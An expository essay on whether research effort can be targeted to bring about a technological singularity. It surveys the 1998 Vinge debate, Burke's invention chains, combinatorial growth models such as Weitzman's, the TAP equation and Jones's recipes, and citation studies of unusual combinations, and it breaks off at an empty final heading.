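# Can technological progress be targeted? Concentrated research effort, unexpected combinations and the singularity

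## The argument and the terms it uses

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of extremely rapid technological change, which most writers on the subject expect to follow the creation of machines more intelligent than people. Some people who want a singularity have proposed to bring it about by concentrating money and researchers on a few technologies. Critics answer that major advances depend on details from apparently unrelated fields and on solving unforeseen problems, so nobody can aim progress at a singularity or predict when one will come.

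Both views appeared in an exchange in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the singularity as Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had described it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list. One of the thirteen was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young enthusiast for the singularity who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", and he explained that this was a target date, not a prediction. He thought the singularity would come when people made it happen, by writing a program that could improve itself.

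Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, asked whether a small group could use a new technology to leave everyone else behind, though he was not addressing Yudkowsky's plan in particular. Sandberg argued that people have to specialise as knowledge grows, and that the possible combinations of fields multiply much faster than the fields themselves. (Ten fields allow 45 pairs and 1,013 groupings of two or more; twenty fields allow 190 pairs and more than a million groupings.) A development project may therefore need specialists from many areas, which sets a minimum size for the group. The group can hire people with the know-how it lacks, but then it is no longer small. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to go on developing technology indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

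He gave no calculation for that range, and the reasoning concerns the size of an effort more than its direction, so a programme with a nation's resources might pass the test. How much a group has to invent for itself also matters. Sandberg pointed out in the same comment that many costly results are published openly in journals and online, where latecomers can use them.

*Targeting* means choosing a technology or goal in advance and concentrating money and people on it. The singularity's advocates usually have in mind a *key technology*, one they expect to lead to many other advances. The novelist David Brin reminded the other commentators that nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s had aroused similar enthusiasm. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, suspected that people regularly make the mistake of focusing on whichever quantity is about to peak and then reading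 all of history as preparation for it. Vinge conceded that this happens but thought computing was a stronger candidate for a key technology than earlier ones, because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence.

### What Vinge claimed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected much faster progress from then on, since the new minds could design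 still more intelligent ones. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced the claim to two points, neither of which requires a quantity to become infinite: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and the progress that follows it would be harder to understand than any before.

Vinge doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. He thought competition would drive people to a singularity whether or not anyone planned it, and that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, though as with an avalanche, "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". But he also listed projects that might bring the singularity about sooner, including chess tournaments for human-computer teams and software to help groups work better. He observed that most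 developers of such tools did not recognise their work as a step toward superhuman intelligence.

A more recent critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, defines the idea more strictly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). On his definition, the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and this growth will continue until it causes a fundamental break in human history. Thorstad disputes the claim about growth, partly on the ground that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds. The critics of targeting make a separate objection. They argue that even if such growth were possible, a singularity could still be useless as a goal, because nobody would know what to work on to reach it.

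### Burke's chains of invention

The best-known popular version of that complaint comes from *Connections*, a 1978 BBC television series in which the science historian James Burke traced modern inventions back through centuries of apparently unrelated events. The companion book covers eight innovations, including the computer, plastics and the atomic bomb, and presents each as the outcome of closely linked events that began in the ancient world. In Burke's account, the people involved acted out of curiosity, religious conviction or a desire for profit, without knowing where their work would lead. He concludes, according to The Drum (2015), that nobody can predict innovation because it comes from unexpected collisions between industries and cultures.

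One of his chains leads from weaving to computing. John Lienhard retells it in the University of Houston's *Connections*, a short talk about the series. In 1801 Joseph-Marie Jacquard built a loom that wove patterns by using the holes in a series of punched cards to control the threads. Charles Babbage adopted punched cards for his analytical engine, which he conceived in 1834 to carry out any sequence of calculations but never completed. Herman Hollerith used them to tabulate the United States census of 1890, and his company became IBM after a merger and a change of name. The Computer History Museum's *1801* adds that IBM's 80-column card of 1928 became a standard way to store data, and when IBM later made digital computers, they used cards of Hollerith's type.

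A *component* is an existing idea, material, method or device that can become part of a new invention, and *recombination* is joining components to make something new. In Hollerith's machine, a clerk laid a card over small mercury cups and pressed spring-loaded pins down on it. Each pin that met a hole dipped into the mercury and closed an electric circuit, and an electromagnet then moved a counter forward by one. Cards, circuits and counters all existed already. Joining a weaver's card to an electric counter is a *distant combination*, because the components come from different fields and people rarely use them together. The punched card was also a *stepping stone*, an intermediate invention that a later one required, whether or not anyone saw the link at the time.

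Hollerith's tabulating machine may not have needed Jacquard's card, although the chain suggests it did. According to The Franklin Institute's *Case Files*, Hollerith drew on conversations about mechanical counting and the Jacquard loom with John Shaw Billings, a colleague at the census, and on the sight of a railway conductor punching tickets. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) reports that the train story came from Hollerith's daughter. The conductor's holes recorded each traveller's hair, eyes and nose, making the ticket a "punch photograph". In a remark quoted in *Computing People in History*, Hollerith credited Billings with suggesting that there ought to be a tabulating machine, which set the goal but didn't specify how to achieve it. Hollerith's first design used a paper strip instead of cards, and Heide (2009) identifies the loom, the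 telegraph transmitter and the Seaton device, an earlier aid to census tallying, as possible models for it.

Babbage's place in the chain is even less certain. His idea lay fallow for a long time, according to another University of Houston talk, and the University of Chicago Magazine describes Babbage and Hollerith as drawing on Jacquard separately. None of these accounts of Hollerith's inspiration names Babbage as a source, so the path from the loom to the census machine looks much the same without him.

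Burke's chains establish that distant combinations have occurred in the history of important machines. Nobody improving looms in 1801 was trying to found a computer industry. But the chains don't establish how often this happens. Lienhard, who defends Burke, grants that a thousand causal chains pass through any event, and constructs one from the Scottish Highland clearances to the Russian Revolution by way of the same loom. Each link in a chain may be sound even if other chains led to the same event or mattered more. A component from a remote field can also be replaceable if the inventor had several possible models, as Hollerith did.

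Burke also works backwards, from a famous invention to its remote ancestors. Someone deciding what research to pay for has to start from the research and estimate the chance that it will lead to something. The share of inventions with ancestors in distant fields can be very different from the share of projects in those fields that lead to an invention. All eight of Burke's inventions could have such ancestors even if only one project in ten thousand in those fields ever led to anything.

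Another episode shows how the selection works. The British navy needed pitch to protect its hulls and lost its American supply after 1776, so a Scottish inventor tried to make a substitute from coal tar. By the time he succeeded, according to TheTVDB's summary of *The Long Chain*, the navy had switched to copper. Later experiments with coal tar produced gas lighting, waterproof clothing and a mauve dye that gave rise to the German chemical industry's growth, and the chain ends in nylon. These are *spillovers*, benefits of research that fall outside the field or organisation that paid for it. The series includes the failed naval project because it led to something later, and has no episodes about failures that led to nothing.

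### The premises and the conclusions

The case against targeting, which may be called the argument from unexpected combinations, is a more general claim than any of Burke's stories. It has four premises:

1. **Combination.** Major advances are new combinations of existing components.
2. **Distance.** The decisive components often come from fields with no visible relation to the goal.
3. **Foresight.** Nobody can tell beforehand which components these will be.
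4. **Obstacles.** Projects meet problems that nobody could have foreseen, and cannot go on until someone solves them.

Critics conclude that concentrating on a few technologies deprives progress of the components it needs, because it takes people and money away from the fields that would have supplied them. They also conclude that no one can plan the path to a singularity or predict when it will happen.

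The major advances in the argument are *breakthroughs*, meaning advances that open many further advances. Studies usually approximate them by very high citation counts, which are an imperfect measure because a much-cited paper may be merely useful or fashionable. Much also depends on what "often" means in the distance premise. If one decisive component in twenty came from an unrelated field, a planner could treat this as a minor problem, but if half did, it would be hard to plan at all. The foresight premise has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, nobody can name the component, but somebody may be able to name the five fields most likely to supply it. On the strong reading, even that is impossible, and only then does a funder do no better than chance.

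A project can have every component it needs and still run into obstacles, so obstacles are a separate problem from failing to foresee components. An unforeseen obstacle defeats a plan only if the people on the project cannot solve it or work around it with the means available to them. Hollerith, for example, found paper strips impractical for so much data, but he switched to cards and kept his goal.

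The conclusion about starvation needs two assumptions that the premises do not contain. The first is that the missing components do not exist yet. Hollerith could borrow the conductor's punch because railways had already developed it for their own purposes. The second is that the concentrated effort is large relative to research as a whole. A programme that takes one per cent of the world's research effort leaves 99 per cent of the possible sources untouched. Sandberg's point about size strengthens the critics' case here, because if only a group as large as a nation or the world economy can sustain development in every area, a serious attempt at a singularity would need more than one per cent of the world's research effort.

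Planning and dating are separate problems, although the other conclusion joins them. Vinge thought nobody could foresee the triggering event, but he still gave a range of dates. He relied on a trend in hardware and on the number of possible routes, which he cited as a reason for confidence. This is a reasonable argument, since if four independent routes each had an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94 per cent, though no one could say which. But three of Vinge's four routes depend on the same hardware, so those three could fail together. Sandberg gave an example of how a trend might change. If the industry expects nanoscale components by 2020 but they arrive in 2030, it may by then have turned to large numbers of parallel processors and have less use for the components. The year 2005 passed without a singularity, but Vinge's range runs to 2030.

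### Four things that targeting can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four aims, and Hollerith's machine and its relatives illustrate all of them.

The most modest aim is to improve a known technology. After 1890 engineers gave the tabulator an automatic card feeder, a better punch, a larger card and a printer. They knew what the machine did and where it was slow, and most of what they needed was close at hand. The distance and foresight premises apply only weakly to such work, although each improvement may take more effort than the last.

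A funder may instead specify a function and leave the means open. Billings wanted a machine to do the mechanical work of counting a population. The Census Bureau held a competition between three systems and chose Hollerith's. By 12 December 1890 it had finished processing the population count, some twenty months sooner than counting by hand would have allowed. This targeting worked even though part of the solution seems to have come from a railway conductor's ticket. The distance premise can therefore be true of a project that succeeds. Hollerith needed a problem definite enough for him to see the ticket's use when he came across it, but he did not need to predict the ticket.

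It is much harder to set out to produce a breakthrough. Babbage aimed at programmable computation and wrote down the essential principles of the digital computer, but he never completed the engine. A census contract meant only for counting people contributed more directly to the company that later sold computers by the thousand. These two cases prove little, but critics have this pattern in mind when they warn against aiming directly at a breakthrough.

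Yudkowsky's target date was for the most ambitious aim, speeding up progress in general. The usual proposal is a *mutual improvement loop*, a set of tools each of which people (or the tools themselves) use to improve the others. With this aim, the planner has no definite function to test a component against, and any field might matter. But the aim does not require a particular invention, so any tool that speeds up research would count as success, even if its makers, like the developers Vinge described, had another purpose in mind.

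## Why combining existing technologies can make progress accelerate

Sandberg points out that combinations of fields of knowledge multiply much faster than the fields do, and the same is true of components. N components can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and 2^N − N − 1 combinations of two or more. Adding one component creates only N new pairs, but it more than doubles the total number of combinations, because the new component can join every existing combination and pair with each single component. With 266 components the total is about 10^80, which Matt Clancy, in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, compares to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

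But we can't infer the rate of progress from the number of possible combinations alone, because almost all of them are useless and somebody has to find the rest. Several economists and biologists have modeled how fast a stock of technologies grows when people combine old ones to make new ones. Their results range from stagnation to infinite growth.

### Weitzman's crossbred ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared invention to an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plant varieties to get better ones. In his model, researchers combine ideas in pairs. With enough work and some luck, a pair yields a new idea, which researchers can then combine with all the others. Weitzman's example is Thomas Edison, who tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found a filament that worked. Once the light bulb existed,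 people could build it into headlights and desk lamps.

In Clancy's numerical example, researchers start with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred works, testing them all gives 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield about 60 more ideas. If researchers continue this way, ignoring fractions of an idea, the stock goes 100, 149, 209, 316, 596, 1,871, 17,591. It grows by 49 per cent in the first round, then by 40, 51, 89, 214 and 840 per cent. The first three rounds show no clear acceleration. Under exponential growth the percentage would stay the same, but here it climbs because the number of pairs rises with the square of the stock.

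The explosion ends when testing becomes too expensive. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million. The 1,871 ideas leave about 1.6 million untested pairs, and testing them all would cost less than a tenth of the United States' GDP in 2020. The 17,591 ideas leave 153 million, which would cost about seven times GDP. From then on, the economy can't afford to test every pair, so having more untested pairs makes no difference. If each success brings in enough income to pay for a fixed number of further tests, growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

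Even steady growth depends on the assumption that a constant share of combinations works. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop altogether if ideas get progressively harder to combine, and it can become infinite if they get easier. The same model can therefore produce stagnation, steady growth or a singularity, depending on the cost of making a combination usable.

### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, calls the things that could arise next, given what exists now, the *adjacent possible*. Nobody could have built a space station before there were rockets. Existing things enable the next ones without necessarily causing them, as Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, put it. Kauffman and various colleagues turned this idea into the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible.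 Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it like this:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed over i = 2, 3, … up to M(t)

M(t) is the number of distinct things that exist at step t, and C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The factor αᵢ is the share of those choices that produces something new. It usually falls as i rises, since five things are harder to join than two. The factor μ is the share of existing things that disappears at each step, as carriages and harness shops did after the car arrived.

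Suppose first that every combination works (each αᵢ is 1) and nothing disappears. Two things make one pair, so the stock rises to 3. Three things make three pairs and one triple, which brings the stock to 7. Seven things make 120 combinations, which brings it to 127, and the next step brings it to about 10^38.

With more realistic success rates, the curve has a long flat stretch before it rises sharply. Cortês and colleagues started the equation with two things and let one combination in 10,000 succeed at each step. The stock took about 7,800 steps to pass ten billion. When they started with ten things instead, it took 20 steps.

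The case with ten things also shows why the flat stretch ends so abruptly. Ten things make 1,013 combinations, so if one in 10,000 succeeds, the first new thing takes about ten steps. It can replace an old thing in any combination, which at least doubles the options and at least halves the wait for the next new thing. The waits are at most about 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 steps and so on, so their total never exceeds 20 steps, however many there are.

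The infinity arises only if time is continuous, in which case infinitely many things arrive within those 20 steps. If time comes in separate steps, each step adds a finite number, so the stock soon becomes extremely large but never infinite. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) warn against treating the date of the infinity as a forecast, because real systems are discrete and finite.

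Obsolescence delays the explosion only slightly unless its rate is extremely close to a threshold, above which the stock dies out. Cortês and colleagues modelled a stock that began with two things and had a success rate of one in a hundred. It passed ten billion after 85 steps if nothing disappeared, and after 94 if 0.1% of the stock disappeared at each step. The threshold was 0.5%, and at 1% the stock dwindled to nothing. Steel and colleagues proved something similar for a version of the model that includes chance. The stock is certain either to explode or to die out, and the expected wait is finite.

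In the model, the date of a singularity is fairly predictable for someone who knows the success rates. In one of Steel and colleagues' examples, the explosion comes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. But nobody knows the success rates for technology, and the date depends heavily on them. For a stock that starts with two things, lowering the success rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 moves the explosion from step 85 to step 7,800.

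The growth curve may also show no sign of the coming acceleration. Cortês and colleagues tried a variant in which people mostly improve single things, at 1 per cent a step, and combinations succeed only once in a million. The stock then follows an ordinary exponential for about 200 steps, until it reaches roughly 17 things and combinations start to dominate growth. Someone fitting a trend at step 150 would reasonably forecast the same exponential growth.

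### A take-off that nobody planned

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. Average incomes changed little for most of human history, then rose at least tenfold in about two centuries. Historians have credited this rise to British political institutions, Calvinism, a new respect for commerce and many other causes. Koppl and colleagues argue that no special cause is necessary. People tinker with whatever is at hand and occasionally combine two or three things into a better one, and they argue that this process is certain to take off eventually. In their model, rulers who seize inventions or kill inventors lower the success rate and delay the take-off but do not prevent it.

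If this is right, the largest acceleration in economic history happened without anyone aiming for it. This supports critics of targeting to the extent that it makes planning look unnecessary. But it is not an argument against the singularity, because the same combinatorial growth that produced one take-off without a plan could produce another.

The historical evidence for the model is weaker than its fit to the curve suggests. Koppl and colleagues chose the success rates so that the model would match world GDP from AD 1 to 2015. They also took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it, so part of the rise was already in the inputs. Their best versions begin in AD 1 with 50 or 88 kinds of goods, but Steel and colleagues guess that Mesopotamia already had thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier, so M in the equation can hardly be a literal count. *Is There a 4th Law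 for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) applies the same equation to the growing complexity of molecules since the start of the universe and of living species over four billion years, which suggests that a good match is not a very discriminating test.

Recent history also does not fit an explosion in progress well. GDP per head in rich countries has grown at a steady rate for about a century. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of United States patents grew exponentially after about 1860, but no faster, while the number of distinct technology codes in those patents grew linearly until 1980. The two trends are consistent if the codes stand for components, because adding components at a steady rate makes the number of possible combinations grow exponentially. In the TAP equation, however, every new combination becomes a component, and the patent record suggests that most inventions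 do not, or at least not in a way that leads examiners to create a new code.

Koppl and colleagues are careful about extrapolating. They recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated, with joking precision, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, well before reaching the pace the curve predicted.

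### How good is the best combination?

The TAP equation counts every new thing equally, which is a strange way to measure progress. As Clancy remarks, the main value of the light bulb was that it was better than the candle, not that it gave people a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) built a model around this difference between having more things and having better ones. In his model the explosion disappears, even though there is no shortage of combinations.

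Jones treats ideas as recipes. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are K = 2^N possible recipes, including those with one ingredient or none. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from some distribution, and most recipes are bad. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The economy uses only the best recipe anyone has found, so growth depends on how the best of K draws improves as K rises.

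After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, which holds the rare, very good recipes. If the tail is exponential, the chance of a productivity above x is e^(−θx), where a larger θ means that good recipes are rarer. The productivity of the best recipe, Z, is roughly the value at which this chance equals 1/K, so e^(−θZ) = 1/K and Z = (log K)/θ. N ingredients give K = 2^N recipes, so log K = N × log 2, and Z grows only in proportion to N. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 multiplies the number of recipes by 1,024 but only doubles the productivity of the best one.

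If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year as well. The explosion in the number of recipes and the growing difficulty of finding a better one cancel out. Other tails give other results:

| Upper tail | Best recipe rises roughly with | Growth of the best recipe when N grows by a fixed percentage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (thinner than exponential) | log N | the same amount each year, so an ever smaller percentage |
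| Normal | √N | exponential, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | N | exponential, at the same rate as N |
| Lognormal | e^√N | faster than exponential |
| Pareto (thick) | 2^(N/β) | explosive |

In the Pareto case, the chance of exceeding x falls only as x^(−β), so extraordinary recipes are much less rare. A singularity by combination is therefore possible in Jones's framework if the upper tail of ideas is thick enough. Growth in his model also depends on new ingredients, which researchers add at an exponential rate because the number of researchers grows exponentially. If that number stopped growing, the growth rate would gradually fall toward zero.

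Jones prefers thin tails and cites patents as evidence. He builds on an older model with a Pareto tail and an exponentially growing number of draws. In that model, each new record is a large proportional improvement, so a constant number of valuable ideas a year is enough for steady growth. With thin tails, the improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. The United States granted about 40,000 patents to its own inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which once seemed to favour the older model. In 2019 it granted 390,000 patents, including 186,000 to its own inventors. A count of breakthrough patents, identified by comparing their texts with those of earlier and later patents, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

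This evidence favors Jones's explanation only weakly. Jones acknowledges that legal changes since 1980 may have altered what a patent is, and breakthrough patents were roughly flat from 1950 to 1980. Weitzman's limit on resources also leads to steady growth, with no assumption about tails, so we can't use the past century's steady growth to choose between the two explanations.

### Generating combinations and testing them

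The two explanations imply very different effects from faster testing. In Weitzman's model a shortage of tests holds growth back, so cheaper tests mean faster growth. With an exponential tail the gain is small. For example, 100 ingredients make about 10^30 recipes, and if researchers could test a thousand times as many, the best recipe would improve by about 10 per cent. With a Pareto tail and β equal to 2, the same increase would make it about 32 times better. The case for AI as a tester of combinations therefore depends on something like a Pareto tail, or on a tester whose speed keeps multiplying.

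One difficulty with Jones's model is that its researchers evaluate a number of recipes that grows faster than exponentially, while people and money grow at most exponentially. Clancy observes that progress in the model would slow down if testing every recipe took resources. Jones answers that only good ideas take time to evaluate, and that people can discard bad ones, such as chicken ice cream, at once. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Chess grandmasters similarly pick strong moves out of an enormous number of lines. Research teams have been getting larger, perhaps because the remaining recipes need more people to judge them.

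This is a plausible account of how people think, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, in which each recipe's productivity is independent of every other's. A cook can reject chicken ice cream without tasting it only because similar dishes were bad. If recipes were independent, experience would not help, and someone would have to try each one. Jones leaves correlated recipes to future work.

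Critics of targeting assume that foresight is limited. On the strong reading of that premise, nobody can guess better than chance which components will matter, so people would have to test combinations more or less blindly, and the number of tests could grow only as fast as the resources for them. With an exponential tail, the best recipe would then improve by a constant amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage. That is hard to reconcile with a century of steady exponential growth, unless the tail is thicker than Jones thinks. Critics who keep the strong reading therefore need either thick tails, which make runaway growth more likely, or some other explanation of past growth.

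Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl take the opposite view from Jones. In their model, as Clancy describes it, researchers get worse at sorting through combinations as the number of combinations grows, and progress slows but never stops. They doubt that artificial intelligence could remove the problem for good. The United States patent office has more than 150,000 detailed categories of technology, and the number of possible combinations of these has over 45,000 digits. No machine could check them all. But the slowdown in the model follows from their assumption that extra combinations eventually stop adding anything. In addition, a searcher who can rule out many combinations at once doesn't need to check every one.

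Taken alone, the premise that new technologies come from combining existing ones therefore favours a singularity. If anything restrains the explosion, it must be slow testing or a scarcity of very good combinations. Both are empirical matters, and studies of papers and patents provide evidence on the second by recording how often unusual combinations turn out to be exceptional.

### Circuits that build on circuits

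None of these models predicts much about which combinations come first. Order is central to the economist W. Brian Arthur's account of technology. He holds that people always build new technologies from existing ones, and that each new technology can then become a component of others. In 1912, for example, people combined the triode vacuum tube with other circuit parts to make the amplifier. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and both led to radio transmitters and receivers. Arthur also counts technologies that use newly discovered physical effects as combinations, because people harness those effects with existing devices. With a definition this broad, the claim that new technologies combine existing ones is almost bound to be true, so it rules out very little.

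Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested the account in a simulation, described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006. They used logic circuits because a computer can establish exactly what each one does. They began with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is false only when both inputs are true. At each step the program picked between 2 and 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they were equal. The program kept the new circuit as a building block if it met a need better than any earlier one, or equally well with fewer parts. It also kept partial successes. One circuit got the higher digits of a sum right but the lowest digit wrong, and a later circuit corrected the error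 and became a working adder.

Within 250,000 steps, the program had built circuits that could add two four-digit binary numbers or test them for equality. Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution* puts the computing time at about 20 hours. A version with a shorter list of needs produced an adder for eight-digit numbers within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 functions have the same numbers of inputs and outputs as that adder, so random wiring from scratch would practically never have found it. For long periods hardly anything happened, and then a key circuit appeared and several others followed quickly. Most circuits were of little use as building blocks, but a few became parts of a great many others.

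Arthur and Polak then took away some of the intermediate needs. A full adder is a small circuit that adds two binary digits and a carried digit, and larger adders consist mostly of full adders. When they removed the full adder from the list of needs, the program failed to build even a two-digit adder in a million steps. Because the full adder no longer earned a reward, nothing favoured keeping the circuits that led to it. Arthur suggests by analogy that radar might not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication. This is a guess about history, but it fits the critics' fear that a research programme devoted to a distant goal will neglect the modest inventions it depends on. Other search experiments with intermediate steps have examined this fear more directly.

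Targeting also worked in the same experiment. When Arthur and Polak cut the list down to needs that are useful for adders, the program produced an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. With the broad list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a four-digit one. The shorter list made the search at least ten times faster in those cases, but it led to a narrower collection of circuits. It worked because the experimenters already knew how engineers build adders and could list the right intermediate needs. When they used random functions as the intermediate needs instead, the program did less well, and it often failed to reach complicated goals that had no regular pattern.

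The computer could also test any circuit against the whole list of needs exactly and immediately, so a failed combination wasted only a fraction of a second. A new drug or alloy may take years to test, and its makers may disagree about whether it has passed. The simulation therefore supports the claim that blind combination can produce complicated things when small successes are rewarded along the way. It doesn't show how fast this would happen where each test is slow, or who would list the intermediate needs for a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

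## Do unusual combinations produce breakthroughs?

Papers cite the earlier work they draw on, and patent offices give each patent codes for the technologies in it, so both provide a partial record of what scientists and inventors combined. Researchers have used these records from millions of papers and patents to test the distance premise, the claim that decisive components often come from unrelated fields. Most of their studies measure whether work that joins remote sources attracts unusually many citations.

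### Measuring how unusual a combination is

The best-known measure comes from Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, who applied it to 17.9 million papers. They let each journal stand for an area of knowledge and recorded which journals each paper cited together. A pair of journals may be rare only because one of them is small, so they also needed to know how often the pair would occur by chance. To find out, they had a computer swap references between papers at random, keeping the number of references in each paper and the number of citations to it unchanged. The z-score of a pair is then

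z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose papers from one year cite journals A and B together 40 times, while the average in the shuffled versions is 100, with a standard deviation of 15. The z-score is (40 − 100)/15 = −4, so the pair appears less often than expected by chance. If journals A and C have the same shuffled average and standard deviation but are cited together 400 times, their z-score is +20. In the real data for 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of about 22 with *Experientia* and about −18 with *Life Sciences*.

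A paper that cites five journals once each contains ten journal pairs. Suppose their z-scores are −12, −4, 12, 20, 35, 50, 60, 80, 90 and 120. The median, 42.5, shows how conventional the paper's typical pair is, and the tenth percentile, here below zero, does the same for its most unusual pairs. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper highly conventional if its median was in the upper half of all papers' medians, and said it had an unusual tail if its tenth percentile was below zero. Judged by their medians, most papers rely mainly on familiar combinations. Half the papers of the 1990s had a median above 99, and fewer than 3 per cent had a median below zero.

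The z-score grows with the number of citations as well as with the size of the gap. If chance would produce a pair 10,000 times, with a standard deviation of 100, and papers cite it 9,600 times, the z-score is again −4. But that pair is only 4 per cent rarer than chance would predict, compared with 60 per cent for A and B. Two large journals can therefore count as an unusual pair even though thousands of papers cite them together.

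### Mostly conventional papers with a few unusual pairs

Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations eight years after publication. For papers from 1990 to 2000 they found the following (the last column follows from the other two):

| Bulk of the paper | Unusual tail? | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
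| Highly conventional | No | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Less conventional | Yes | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Less conventional | No | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

Most people who cite the study quote the first row. Papers that added a few unusual pairs to a very conventional base became hits almost twice as often as the average paper. But such papers are rare and made up only about an eighth of the hits, while papers without unusual pairs made up about 60 per cent. If we group papers only by whether they had unusual pairs, those that did became hits about 6.1 per cent of the time and the rest about 4.5 per cent.

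This modestly supports the distance premise. About 40 per cent of hits drew on some unusual pair of journals, which may well count as "often", but so did a third of all papers. Conventionality mattered at least as much. Whether or not papers included unusual pairs, impact peaked among those that were more conventional than 85 to 95 per cent of the others.

In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) repeated the analysis on 38 million papers from a different database. Papers of the mixed type again did best, with 7.85 hits per 100 in the 1990s. Their advantage has been shrinking, though, with their hit rate falling from 9.08 per 100 in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s. Ke and colleagues suggest that links to already famous work now do more to make a paper highly cited.

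Someone planning a research programme can encourage unusual combinations without knowing which unusual component will matter. In Uzzi and colleagues' data, half of the papers with three or more authors had a tail of unusual reference combinations, compared with 36 per cent of papers by one author, and the larger teams were no less conventional in the bulk of their references. But bringing together people from different countries is not enough. In *International Research Collaboration*, Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018) found that international teams combined more conventional sources, although they had expected the opposite. They suspect that the difficulty of communicating across borders leads such teams to make safer choices.

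### Lower averages and wider extremes

Comparing hit rates leaves out what happens to the unusual work that does not succeed. *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming, 2001) studied this in patents, treating the patent office's technology subclasses as components and citations from later patents as a sign of usefulness. Inventors who worked with unfamiliar components and combinations produced less useful inventions on average, but their results varied more, which can mean both more failures and more breakthroughs.

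Unfamiliar combinations can be worth less on average than familiar ones and still produce breakthroughs more often, if their value varies more. Suppose the value of familiar combinations averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the value of unfamiliar ones averages 4 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a normal curve. Then about 4 per cent of the unfamiliar combinations are worth more than 11, roughly thirty times the 0.13 per cent of familiar ones that are.

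Whether a funder should want the wider spread depends on how the results combine. In Jones's model only the best recipe counts, so failures do little harm and variability is an advantage. Variability is a disadvantage in a project that needs twenty new parts to work at the same time, because a single failure can stop it. Most large engineering programmes are closer to the second case, so their managers have good reason to prefer familiar components when they are available.

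Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found a similar spread in scientific papers published in 2001. They looked for papers that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together, and judged how far apart the two journals were by comparing the other journals cited alongside each. According to Wagner and colleagues, the more novel papers were more likely either to become big hits or to go unnoticed. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals and to be recognised late. Ke and colleagues add that novel papers were less likely than others to become highly cited over a short period. A funder who judged projects by their citations after three years would therefore tend to drop the kind of work that is more likely to become a big hit in the long run.

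The delay may come more from the scientific audience than from the ideas. Ke (2020), in *Technological impact of biomedical research*, checked which of 3.7 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999 were later cited in patents. Patents cited about 8 per cent of papers in the least novel of three categories and about 14 per cent in the most novel. Novel papers also received their first patent citation sooner than other papers. Inventors have less reason than scientists to defend a field's habits, so they may be quicker to use a result that departs from them.

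### Predictable combinations and successful surprises

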